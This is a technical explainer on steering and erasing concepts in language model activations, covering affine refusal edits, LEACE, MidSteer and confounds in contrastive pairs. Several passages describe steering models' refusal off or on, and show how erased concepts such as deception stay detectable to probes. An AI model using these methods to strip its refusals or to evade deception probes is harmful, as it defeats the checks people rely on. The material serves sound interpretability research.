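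Researchers who switch off whole components of a model face the same choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output. A popular alternative, mean ablation, replaces the output with its average over some reference distribution. Setting the output to zero implicitly assumes that this average is zero, even though it uses no reference data.

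### The affine edit

In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) propose a steering method to address this problem. A linear function of an activation must be zero at the origin. An affine function can add a constant, so if a behavior's strength is an affine function of the activation, its zero point can lie anywhere.

Take a direction r and a reference point v₀, and measure the strength α of the behavior from that point:

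α = r·(v − v₀) / |r|²

To set the strength to a chosen value, the edit removes the activation's component along r, puts back the component that v₀ has, and adds α times r. If proj(v) stands for the part of v that lies along r, this gives

v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(v₀) + αr

Marshall and colleagues then impose two requirements. With α = 0, the edited activations should have the same average as the examples without the behavior, r⁻. With α = 1, they should have the same average as the examples with it, r⁺. Looking only at the components along r, the requirement for α = 0 gives proj(v₀) = proj(r⁻), so r⁻ can serve as the reference point. Subtracting it from the requirement for α = 1 gives r = r⁺ − r⁻, the ordinary difference in means at its full length. The edit is therefore

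v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + α(r⁺ − r⁻)

In the example, setting α = 0 moves the coordinate to 40 and setting α = 1 moves it to 44, regardless of its previous value. Ordinary steering adds 4 to the current coordinate, so an activation at 44 ends up at 48. Projecting r out and then adding it back, as Arditi and colleagues did, gives a coordinate of 4, which is nine class gaps below ordinary text.

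The edited average fully matches r⁻ or r⁺ only if the input text is a mixture of the two example sets. On other text, the edit makes the average match only along r and leaves it unchanged in every other direction. The examples without the behavior therefore determine both the direction of the edit and the point to which it moves each activation.

Marshall and colleagues tested the edit on refusal in ten open-weight models, applying it to every token at one layer near the middle. They wanted a given α to produce the same degree of refusal for every prompt. The affine edit came closer to this than adding a multiple of r did, but in some models no method fully controlled refusal.

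The most direct evidence about the zero point comes from a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Projecting through the origin made this model produce nonsense, while the affine edit gave coherent text. This is only one model, and the paper gives an example of the failure without measuring how often it happened. But with α = 0 the two edits differ only by a constant vector, so a bad direction can't explain why only one worked.

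Transformers can have the same problem. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, studied the last layer of eight models and found that edits measured from the origin disturb ordinary text when the direction overlaps with the activations' shared offset. In one model the text collapsed into repetition. According to their analysis, a fixed reference point only partly solves the problem, because the size of the offset varies from one ordinary text to another.

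### What the linear guarantee requires

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, leaves a linear classifier with nothing to use while changing the activations as little as possible. Its inventors, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, state the guarantee as follows. On the distribution used to fit the edit, no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. (Most losses used to train classifiers are convex.)

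Linear classifiers can do no better than a constant prediction if and only if all the classes have the same average activation. The proof that equal averages are sufficient replaces each activation with the average of its class. This leaves a linear classifier's average score in each class unchanged and, because the loss is convex, cannot increase the expected loss. If the class averages are equal, all the replacements are identical, so the classifier can do no better than a constant. If the averages differ, a classifier with a suitable weight on the difference beats every constant under the usual cross-entropy loss.

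For a concept with two classes, let δ be the difference between the class means. An edit that multiplies activations by a matrix M and adds a constant turns δ into Mδ, so it meets the guarantee exactly when Mδ = 0. LEACE, the affine edit and the plain projection through the origin all satisfy this condition, so the guarantee holds both for the edit that made RWKV produce nonsense and for the one that kept it coherent.

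The guarantee also covers loss, not accuracy. Suppose that after an edit, some linear score is 1 for three quarters of the positive examples, −3 for the rest, and 0 for all the negative examples. Both classes average 0, so a linear classifier trained on this score with a convex loss would do no better than a constant prediction. But a threshold of 0.5 identifies 75% of the positives without flagging any negatives. Activations may rarely be this skewed, but a detector with a threshold can in principle find a concept that LEACE has erased, even on the data used to fit the edit.

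### LEACE step by step

The LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

where W is the whitening matrix from the fitting data. For a two-class concept, the computation has four steps:

1. Center the activation by subtracting μ, the average over all the fitting data.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by W.
3. Project it with P, which keeps only the part along the whitened difference in means, Wδ.
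4. Unwhiten that part by multiplying it by W⁻¹, which returns it to the original units.

Subtracting the outcome from x gives the edited activation. (If the covariance has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) Multiplying out the matrices for two classes gives a simpler form:

r(x) = x − δ · w·(x − μ) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ

The vector w is the discriminant probe. LEACE uses it to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then moves the activation along the difference in means, which is a better direction for editing.

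For example, suppose δ = (2, 2) and, within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The probe is proportional to (1, 4). LEACE moves an activation at μ + (2, 0) to μ + (1.6, −0.4), a distance of 0.57. An orthogonal projection with the same reference point would move it to μ + (1, −1), a distance of 1.41. LEACE makes the smaller change because the first coordinate is noisy, so a high value there is weak evidence for the concept. If the classes are equally common, the average squared change is 3.6 for LEACE and 4.5 for the orthogonal projection.

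The simpler form also separates the effects of the reference data. The guarantee that both classes end up with equal averages depends only on δ. It still holds if we replace Σ with the covariance of another corpus or μ with another point, because w·δ cancels and the edit removes exactly δ from the difference between the classes. The covariance determines how much else the edit changes, and μ determines where the edited activations end up. If activations average 44 with the concept and 40 without it, and the two classes are equally common in the fitting data, LEACE gives both an average of 42. If only a tenth of the fitting data had the concept, LEACE would give both an average of 40.4. The affine edit gives both an average of 40 in either case.

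### Erasing a concept at every layer

An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so an eraser fitted to a later layer of the unedited model may no longer work. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit their erasers in sequence. They edit the activations at the first layer, run them through to the second, fit an eraser to the resulting activations, and continue through the last layer.

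They used this to remove part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every block of several LLaMA and Pythia models. They fitted it on about four million tokens of general text per model family. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73. With SAL, an older method that also equalizes the class averages, it rose to 3.24. SAL has no reference point and doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. One or both of these differences must matter a lot for side effects, but the comparison doesn't separate them.

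Belrose and colleagues take the increase in error under LEACE as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, which left the error in LLaMA 7B at 0.69. But random directions usually contain little of the variance, so the control edits were probably much smaller. In Pythia 6.9B, the error after LEACE was 3.57, higher than the 2.66 from predicting each token from its frequency alone, so the edit probably removed more than the model's knowledge of grammar.

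### Erasing with known labels

In many experiments the researcher knows the label of every input, and the smallest possible erasure is then even simpler. If p is the share of examples with the concept and z is 1 for those examples and 0 for the others, a follow-up post by EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, shows that the best edit is

x′ = x + (p − z)δ

This edit moves the two class averages to the same point without using covariance. Because it shifts the two classes differently, it can make the concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 in 60% of positive examples and 40% of negative ones. With balanced classes, the edit subtracts 0.1 from the positives and adds 0.1 to the negatives. Both classes now average 0.5, but the positives have the values −0.1 and 0.9, and the negatives have 0.1 and 1.1. This raises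 the best accuracy a nonlinear classifier can get from the coordinate from 60% to 100%.

EleutherAI observed this backfiring in preliminary experiments, where neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Standard LEACE cannot add information in this way because it applies the same formula to every input.

### Which direction is safe when the labels are wrong

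A researcher's labels may not match the concept the model uses. For instance, the labels might separate true statements from false ones, while the model's later layers respond to whether most people would believe a statement. EleutherAI also proved which direction is safest to edit along in that situation.

Suppose the later layers use a linear score β·x + a, where β is unknown. The proof assumes only that this score would predict the researcher's labels better than a constant would. If β·δ were zero or negative, the examples labeled positive would score no higher on average than the others, and a constant would predict the labels at least as well. So β·δ must be positive, and adding δ raises the model's score for every β that satisfies the assumption.

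No other direction has this property. For example, if δ = (1, 0) and β = (1, −20), then β·δ is 1. If the researcher instead adds u = (1, 0.1), β·u is −1, so the edit pushes the model the wrong way. Any direction with a component perpendicular to δ can fail in the same way, because β could have a large negative weight on that component.

The argument is a good reason to prefer the difference in means to the weights of a trained probe, but it guarantees only the sign of the effect, so β·δ could be positive but tiny. The result also applies to every score that predicts the labels better than a constant, including scores the researcher doesn't care about. If all the deceptive examples concern money and the others don't, a finance score also predicts the labels, so adding δ is certain to raise the finance score along with the deception score.

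### Why LEACE did not improve refusal steering

In preliminary experiments on refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE did not make control more consistent across prompts, and in many cases it made things worse. They report no numbers. We might have expected LEACE to steer at least as well as the affine edit, because it also changes activations only along δ and does so with the least average disturbance. Marshall and colleagues suggest that linear edits may not be able to erase refusal completely.

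One possible explanation is that LEACE gives every activation the same score on the probe w but still lets the coordinate along δ vary, whereas the affine edit makes that coordinate the same for every activation. In the two-coordinate example, the activation that LEACE moved to μ + (1.6, −0.4) still lies 0.85 from μ along δ. If the later layers respond to that coordinate, refusal will continue to depend on the prompt.

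The inconsistent control could also come from error in estimating the covariance. Refitting LEACE with a covariance from a large general corpus would help distinguish these explanations. If control remained inconsistent, the varying coordinate would be the more likely cause.

### MidSteer

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from removing a concept to replacing it with another. It also proves that the plain projection is the same as LEACE if the activations have a mean of zero and the identity matrix as their covariance. By the two-class formula, it is enough for the overall mean to have no component along δ and for δ to be an eigenvector of the covariance. Activations with a large offset and a few high-variance coordinates are unlikely to meet even these weaker conditions.

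To replace concepts, some researchers subtract the component along a direction twice, which reflects the activation through the origin. This works in both directions. An edit meant to turn horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer instead requires the edited activations to vary with the source concept as the original ones vary with the target. If c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of the activations with the source and target labels, the smallest edit that achieves this is

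f(x) = x + (c₂ − c₁) · c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)

The fraction measures how strongly the source concept is present. The edit removes that amount of the source and adds the same amount of the target. When c₂ = 0, the edit reduces to LEACE.

Gaintseva and colleagues estimated c₁ and c₂ from 1,000 prompts on each concept. They estimated Σ from 50,000 broad prompts unrelated to the concepts, so it needs computing only once per model. In Llama 2 7B, the results changed little beyond about 5,000 prompts. The edit turns c₁ into c₂ whatever Σ is, so the main requirement still holds when Σ comes from different data, but the edit is no longer exactly the smallest one for either dataset.

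They edited the outputs of every attention block in two chat models to replace toxicity with helpfulness. The table shows classifier scores for the strongest edit they tested. Lower toxicity and higher helpfulness are better. LEACE-Switch is a version of LEACE that reverses a concept instead of erasing it.

| Edit | Toxicity, Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness, Llama 2 7B | Toxicity, Qwen2.5 14B | Helpfulness, Qwen2.5 14B |
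|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 0.265 | 0.081 |
| Plain edit | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.239 | 0.031 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 0.244 | 0.081 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 0.256 | 0.081 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity most in Llama 2 but least in Qwen2.5. Helpfulness did not rise in either model, so the edit at best suppressed the source concept without adding the target. Toxicity rose and fell irregularly as the strength increased, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

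The evidence that MidSteer and LEACE-Switch do less damage is stronger. In Llama 2, the plain edit lowered the average score for four unrelated concepts, such as creativity and mathematics, from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. The other two edits left it at about 8.5. The zero point may explain much of this gap. At a strength of 5, the plain edit moves an ordinary activation from 40 to −160, whereas an edit measured from the mean would barely move it. But both of the better edits also use the covariance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the zero point or the covariance made the difference.

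### The guarantee on new data

All of these guarantees apply only to the data that supplied the averages. Suppose the difference in means is δ on the fitting data and δ′ on new text. After LEACE, the difference on the new text is

δ′ − δ · (w·δ′) / (w·δ)

This is zero only if δ′ lies along δ. In the earlier example, every deceptive text was about money, so δ mixed topic with deception. If an edit fitted on those examples were applied to texts that differ only in deception, a linear classifier could still find a difference between the classes.

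Sampling error has a similar effect even without domain shift. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that for a strong concept the squared length of the leftover difference, in whitened units, grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. They applied LEACE to embeddings (vectors that represent whole inputs) of celebrity photographs from four image models, not language models. The photographs had labels for attributes such as smiling, and they erased one attribute in each of 85 pairs.

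On the fitting data, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The algebra guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that the concept is gone. For photographs of new people, linear classifiers reached 0.54–0.55 on average, depending on the model, and small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90. Sampling error therefore did much less harm here than the guarantee's restriction to linear classifiers.

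### Erasure overall and within each task

He and colleagues also prove that LEACE can leave a concept linearly detectable within subgroups of the data used to fit it. The proof concerns a concept to erase and a separate task label to preserve. Let π₁ be the share of examples with the concept that have the task label, and π₀ the share of examples without the concept that have it. The concept and the task label are associated if π₁ and π₀ differ.

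Take any linear score of the edited activations, and suppose the concept is erased within each task label. The score then has some average g₁ for all examples with the task label, whether or not they have the concept, and some average g₀ for all the others. Its overall average is

- g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) for examples with the concept
- g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) for examples without it

The difference is (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀), which must be zero if the concept is erased overall. If the concept and the task are associated, then g₁ must equal g₀, so the score has the same average with or without the task label. This holds for every linear score, so in that case an edit can erase the concept both overall and within each task label only by destroying the linear signal for the task.

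For example, suppose we want to erase deception but preserve a score for finance, which is 10 for texts about finance and 0 for others. If 80% of deceptive texts are about finance, their average score is 8. If 30% of honest texts are, their average is 3. Erasing deception across all texts requires making these averages equal, and one way is to subtract 5 from the score of every deceptive text. But among texts about finance, honest ones now score 10 and deceptive ones score 5, so the score can be used to detect deception within that topic, which was impossible before the edit.

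He and colleagues show that LEACE can also fail when the concept and the task are unrelated. For a two-class concept, LEACE removes only one direction, so if the concept has different directions within the two task groups, at least one of them partly remains.

They tested the conflict on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on X-rays. The last column shows results for a variant of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis but lacks the overall guarantee.

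| What the classifier detects | Unedited | LEACE | Within-diagnosis LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, better of linear and neural | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

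LEACE considerably impaired linear detection of collapsed lungs, but tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A test on all patients together could easily have missed this. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, so an AUROC of 0.804 from the edited embeddings would suggest that they contain no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. The within-diagnosis variant avoided most of the damage and hid the tube about equally well within each diagnosis.

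The incompatibility explains only a small part of the leakage. To remove sampling error, He and colleagues fitted and tested LEACE on the same embeddings. A linear classifier that also received the diagnosis reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and about 0.5 after the within-diagnosis variant. Most of the 0.771 therefore comes from nonlinear information, which neither edit is designed to remove. The variant also had an advantage only when the labels were strongly associated. Across the 85 pairs of photograph attributes, most of them weakly associated, its reduction in task damage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

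The proof applies to any set of vectors, including language model activations, but the sizes of these effects may not carry over. Belrose and colleagues found a related pattern in BERT, using short biographies labeled by gender and profession. LEACE reduced linear prediction of gender to chance. The gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158. This gap compares men and women within the same profession, and erasing gender across the whole dataset does not equalize the two groups within each profession.

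Nonlinear erasure faces the same conflict. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to remove a concept from an activation and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the resulting code and the concept's value. Their guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and a code that is fully independent of the concept, which a trained network can probably only approximate. As He and colleagues prove, even a fully independent code that is still informative about an associated task must reveal something about the concept within at least one task group. A researcher who erases deception from a language model should therefore test for it separately in texts about finance and in other texts, using both linear and nonlinear probes on texts that were not used to fit the edit.

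## Contrastive pairs: what the two sets differ in

A researcher who computes a difference in means decides which examples go into each set, but the subtraction itself uses no information about the concept. Suppose each activation is a sum of features, where feature j is a fixed vector fⱼ multiplied by a strength zⱼ that varies from text to text. Then the difference in means is

v = Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ⁺ − z̄ⱼ⁻) fⱼ

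where z̄ⱼ⁺ and z̄ⱼ⁻ are the average strengths in the positive and negative sets. Every feature whose average differs between the sets ends up in v. A feature can vary enormously within each set and still drop out, as long as its two averages are equal. Contrastive pairs make many averages equal without anyone having to list the features. If both members of every pair contain the same question, anything that depends only on the question cancels.

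### Four ways to build the sets

Contrastive pairs often consist of the same question with opposite answers. In the multiple-choice version that Im and Li tested, both inputs contain the same question and options, and only the answer letter at the end differs. Braun notes that researchers often prefer multiple choice because they can generate symmetrical pairs and measure the effect of steering more easily. Researchers can instead write the two answers out in full.

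A second way to build contrastive pairs is to put opposite instructions before the same text. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 such pairs per behavior. The two prompts in a pair share a template and a text, but one tells the model to express the behavior and the other tells it to suppress it. The activation is taken from the last token of each prompt. Because the instructions differ, their wording does not cancel out, and the vector may partly represent having been told to behave in a certain way.

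Researchers can also match topics without matching whole texts. *AutoLexSteer* prompts a language model for two lists of clues, one for a target word and one for a related word from the same field. The lists must share two or three clues, contain four or five that distinguish the two words, and be similar in style, length and difficulty.

The last option is to use unrelated general text as the negative set. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to biomedical questions with answers from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. This is reasonable when the concept is a topic, but it would be a poor way to isolate deception.

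| Construction | What cancels | What tends to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite answers, by letter | Question and options | Answer letter, last token |
| Opposite answers, written out | Question | Length and wording of the answers, last token |
| Opposite instructions | Text and template | Wording of the instructions |
| Matched topics | Broad subject | Style, length, specific vocabulary |
| General text | Whatever both sets share | Topic, format, length, style |

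Paired examples can still differ in more than the intended attribute. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), one formality pair contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. These differ in medium and audience as well as formality. Adding more pairs of this kind would give a more precise estimate of the mixture of all three differences, but would not isolate formality.

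Even minimal pairs have this problem if they all contrast the same two words. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) fills 100 subjects into a template to get pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Averaging over the subjects removes what is specific to chefs or teachers from the vector. But every pair ends in "happy" and "sad", so the vector still includes whatever distinguishes them as words, especially if the researcher reads the last token. Adding synonyms would help with this in a way that adding more subjects would not.

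Researchers must also choose whether the negative examples express the opposite or are neutral. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered with vectors of equal length from both kinds of comparison and scored the results with a classifier that separates the two opposites. The vector from opposites raised the score by 0.294 standardized units on average, and the vector from neutral text raised it by 0.055. The test was biased toward the vector from opposites, because the classifier had learned the same contrast.

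### The answer letter

If the desired answer has the letter A in a share p of the pairs, the vector contains 2p − 1 times the difference between the activations for A and B. Making A the desired answer in exactly half the pairs removes this term. Assigning letters at random to 50 pairs typically leaves about 14% of the difference, which could still matter if the letter affects the activation much more than the behavior does.

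In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested vectors built without balancing the answer letters across labels. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviors in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. While they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They subtracted activations on scenarios with one label from activations on scenarios with another, reading both just before the answer. The last token was therefore the same in both, but the model was about to produce a different letter. They then kept each vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which label.

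With the original letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the other answer by 4.63, after adjusting for the effect of random vectors. Under the five other letter assignments, steering still raised the log-likelihood of the original target letter relative to the other original letter by 3.00 to 4.13. The gain for the answer with the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

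If we assume that the effects of letter and meaning are additive, we can separate them by averaging over all six assignments, because each effect then averages to zero in the other's measure. This gives about 3.6 for the letter and 1.0 for the meaning. They sum to almost exactly 4.63, so the assumption seems reasonable. Each letter also kept its row on the page in this test, but when a further test shuffled the rows, the letter had a larger effect than the row in all four models.

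Gao and colleagues found a few directions along which the model's preference between letters changes most. The vector's component in the space of those directions had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length (a cosine of 0.39) but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. A confound can therefore control most of what a vector does while making up a fairly small part of it. Reading the activation at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the answer options, reduced the letter effect by 98%.

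However, meaning had a larger effect than the letter in Qwen2.5, and in all four models taken together on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labeled bad, OK or good. The Social Chemistry result may have more to do with the layer than the dataset. That test used middle layers, while the main NormBank test used later ones, and on NormBank the letter effect overtook the effect of meaning only past the middle of the network.

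Gao and colleagues also tried published vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector made the models much more likely to choose the letter of the refusing answer, but they refused no more often in free text. The sycophancy vector showed the reverse pattern. A multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence about how a vector affects ordinary responses.

### Which answer the model already prefers

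Writing the answers out removes the difference in letters, but correct and wrong answers can still differ in how much probability the model gives them. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated correctness from probability by sorting questions into two groups. The model gave the correct answer much more probability than the wrong one in the first group, and much less in the second. Within each group, they subtracted the model's representations of wrong answers from those of correct answers. On three datasets and two models, the two resulting vectors pointed in opposing directions in a two-dimensional projection, although "correct" and "wrong" meant the same thing in both groups.

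The effect on probes was similar. Yu and colleagues trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, using the more likely answer in each pair as the positive example. On school science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B still chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing the answer whose words had the highest average probability under the model.

Steering gave the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B. A single fixed vector, computed from correct minus wrong answers, pushed the model toward whichever answer it already assigned a higher probability, whether that answer was correct or wrong.

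These experiments are good evidence that likelihood is a confound in such pairs, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle that these methods do not probe or steer concepts at all. A model that gives a wrong answer most of the probability may in some sense represent that answer as correct, so the vector could track what the model represents as true. The projection also shows only the two directions of greatest variation, so the opposing vectors may share a component that it leaves out. Their cosine similarity in the full space would be more informative.

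A researcher could balance the pairs so that the correct answer is the more probable one in half of them. Choosing only pairs whose answers have nearly equal probabilities would also remove the confound, but Yu and colleagues found that the activation differences in such pairs are shorter and agree less in direction.

### Why pairing reduces noise

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the activations in each set have variance s² along some direction, and the two members of a pair have correlation c. The variance of one paired difference is

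s² + s² − 2cs² = 2s²(1 − c)

and the average of n pairs has variance 2s²(1 − c)/n. For unrelated sets, c is zero. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore worth as much as ten times the data, and a negative correlation would make pairing harmful.

Matched pairs help because the researcher collects both sets using the same questions. With separate questions, one set will by chance contain a few more about medicine, say, and the vector will partly represent that topic. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out that the average difference between matched pairs equals the difference between the two sets' means, so shuffling the partners afterwards would leave the vector unchanged.

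The gain can be large in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the earlier example of whitened activations, with 4,000 dimensions and 100 examples of each class, the sampling error had length 8.9. If the true difference has length 3, the cosine between the estimate and the true difference is only about 0.32. Pairs with c = 0.9 would shorten the error to 2.8 and raise the cosine to 0.73.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a measured example, though its scores come from gradients, not activations. The difference between two conditions was 0.502 standard deviations when the analysis paired the scores by test item, and 0.080 when it treated the conditions as independent samples. If both conditions have the same variance, this implies that their scores on the same items have a correlation of about 0.987. Independent samples would then have to be almost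 80 times as large to estimate the difference equally precisely.

### Means, principal components and classifiers

Im and Li tested three ways to turn the pairs into a direction: the mean difference (which minimizes the average squared error), the first principal component of the differences, and the weights of a trained classifier. The table gives their results for a Llama chat model. The first three columns show accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The last three are based on free-text answers, which GPT-4 rated for the behavior on a scale of 1 to 10. They show the rating after adding the vector minus the rating after subtracting it.

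| Behavior | Mean, choice | Component, choice | Classifier, choice | Mean, text | Component, text | Classifier, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74% | 48% | 52% | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 90% | 68% | 82% | 2.28 | −0.16 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 64% | 48% | 50% | 2.66 | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 90% | 64% | 80% | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 80% | 32% | 36% | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
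| Survival instinct | 64% | 58% | 44% | 0.89 | 0.14 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 62% | 56% | 54% | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2.52 |

(Corrigibility means accepting correction by humans. One-boxing is one of the two choices in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.)

Principal component analysis has a theoretical weakness here. It first subtracts the average of the differences, which is the vector we want. If every pair differed by exactly v, this would leave no variance and therefore no first component. In real data, the method finds the direction along which the differences vary most around their average.

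A related method that does not subtract the average performs much better. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests a version that measures the positive activations from the mean of the negatives and takes the direction with the largest average squared projection. This combines the variance along that direction with the squared mean difference. On steering towards emotions, it scored 60.7 in Qwen3 8B and 78.4 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 61.9 and 78.9 for the difference in means. Both papers call their method RepE, but the methods differ, so a poor result for one is not evidence against the other.

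Im and Li's multiple-choice test is also weaker evidence about the components' direction than it appears. They scaled each component to length one and multiplied it by at most three, which may be too little to affect the model. For refusal, accuracy was 64% whether they added or subtracted the component. A second method, which computes the component from the activations instead of the differences, finds a different direction, but adding its vector gave almost the same average answer probabilities as the first for all seven behaviors. Most likely neither vector moved the model far from its unsteered behavior.

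The classifier did better than the mean difference on three of the seven behaviors in free text, and by a wide margin on corrigibility and wealth seeking. On questions the model already answered in the desired way, the mean difference lowered the average probability of the desired answer by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier raised it by 1 to 12. Im and Li attribute the drop to the mean difference's objective, which moves negative examples onto positive ones and takes no account of examples that are already positive. A leftover preference for one answer letter would also lower the probability of desired answers that have the other letter. Reporting the results separately for each letter would help distinguish the two explanations.

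### Contrastive covariance steering

A researcher who cannot match the examples can try to remove the confounds afterwards. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, from October 2026, does this by comparing the target concept with many other concepts. The idea is that if the other concepts' examples also vary along a direction, such as topic, that direction probably isn't specific to the target.

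After centering on the mean of the class means, μ_G, the target's displacement is δ = μ_t − μ_G. For each class c the method then computes a scatter matrix, the average of xxᵀ over the centered activations x in that class:

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

Here Σ_c is the covariance within the class and δ_c is the class's own displacement.

The objective rewards scatter in the target class and penalizes the average scatter S̄ of the other classes, with a weight r that sets the size of the penalty:

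A = S_t − r S̄

The method looks for k perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix W, that make the trace of WᵀAW as large as possible. This has an exact solution. For a single unit vector w, the quantity wᵀAw is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of A, so it is largest when w is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For k vectors, the solution is the k leading eigenvectors. The steering vector is the part of the displacement that lies in their span:

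v = WWᵀδ

For example, suppose δ is 3 in topic and 2 in the concept, and the target class has variance 1 in each. The plain displacement has a cosine of 0.55 with the concept. If the other classes have a scatter of 12 in topic and 0.5 in the concept, keeping one eigenvector gives a cosine of 0.86 for r = 1 and 0.98 for r = 3. If the other classes instead all concern one topic and have a topic scatter of only 0.25, the cosine for r = 1 is 0.55, no better than that of the plain displacement. Like whitening, the method depends on reference data that varies in the confound.

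The paper tests the method by deliberately introducing a confound. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, the researchers grouped the instructions into five topics. They built a balanced training set and another of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The score combines ratings from 0 to 2 for how well the model expresses the concept, follows the instruction and writes fluently.

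| Vector | Score, balanced | Score, skewed | Cosine with the topic, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the grand mean | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew reduced the plain displacement's score by 46%. The projected vector kept 88% of its score, which implies a balanced score of about 0.62. Using topic labels to delete the topic direction from the displacement gave 0.583, which serves as an upper reference. Without topic labels, the projection recovered about 86% of the gap between the plain displacement and this reference.

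The main experiments used real datasets without a planted topic. The method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and domain, and 23 human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the automated judge. It had more settings to tune than most of the other methods, but it still beat them in 10 of the 12 cases with k and r fixed. On AxBench, five to ten other concepts were enough to get most of the benefit, and 50 did slightly worse than 20.

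The planted test covers a confound that also varies among the other concepts, which is the kind the method should handle best. If all the deceptive examples were chat transcripts and all the others were web pages, the format would add to the target's scatter but add little to the scatter of the other concepts. The format direction would then score well on the objective, and the projection would keep it. The method would still need matched examples, or at least some other concepts in chat format.

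### Pairing by nearest neighbor

In September 2026, Hiramatsu and colleagues tried to recover pairs from unpaired data. They collected an activation for every token in the responses of both sets, then, in batches, paired each positive activation with the negative activation most similar to it by cosine similarity. The same negative activation could be paired with several positive ones. They hoped that the similar tokens in each pair would cancel out and leave the difference in context.

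Pairing each positive with a similar negative and averaging the differences is equivalent to changing the reference distribution. The average is the mean of the positives minus a weighted mean of the negatives, in which each negative counts once for each positive it is paired with. Negatives that resemble no positive are left unpaired, so they get no weight.

The search has two drawbacks. First, in a model with rogue dimensions, one or two coordinates may determine which activations count as neighbors, so standardizing first would be sensible. Second, the search matches on the concept as well as the confounds. The honest text closest to a deceptive one will tend to look unusually deceptive, and subtracting its activation removes some of the deception signal.

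Hiramatsu and colleagues used the pairs to split a steering vector into parts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learned 16 directions and rebuilt each pair's difference from a few of them. When the pairs contrasted biomedical with general text, the surviving directions included cell signaling, medical treatment and the language of research studies. Steering with the plain difference in means produced a looser mixture of such themes.

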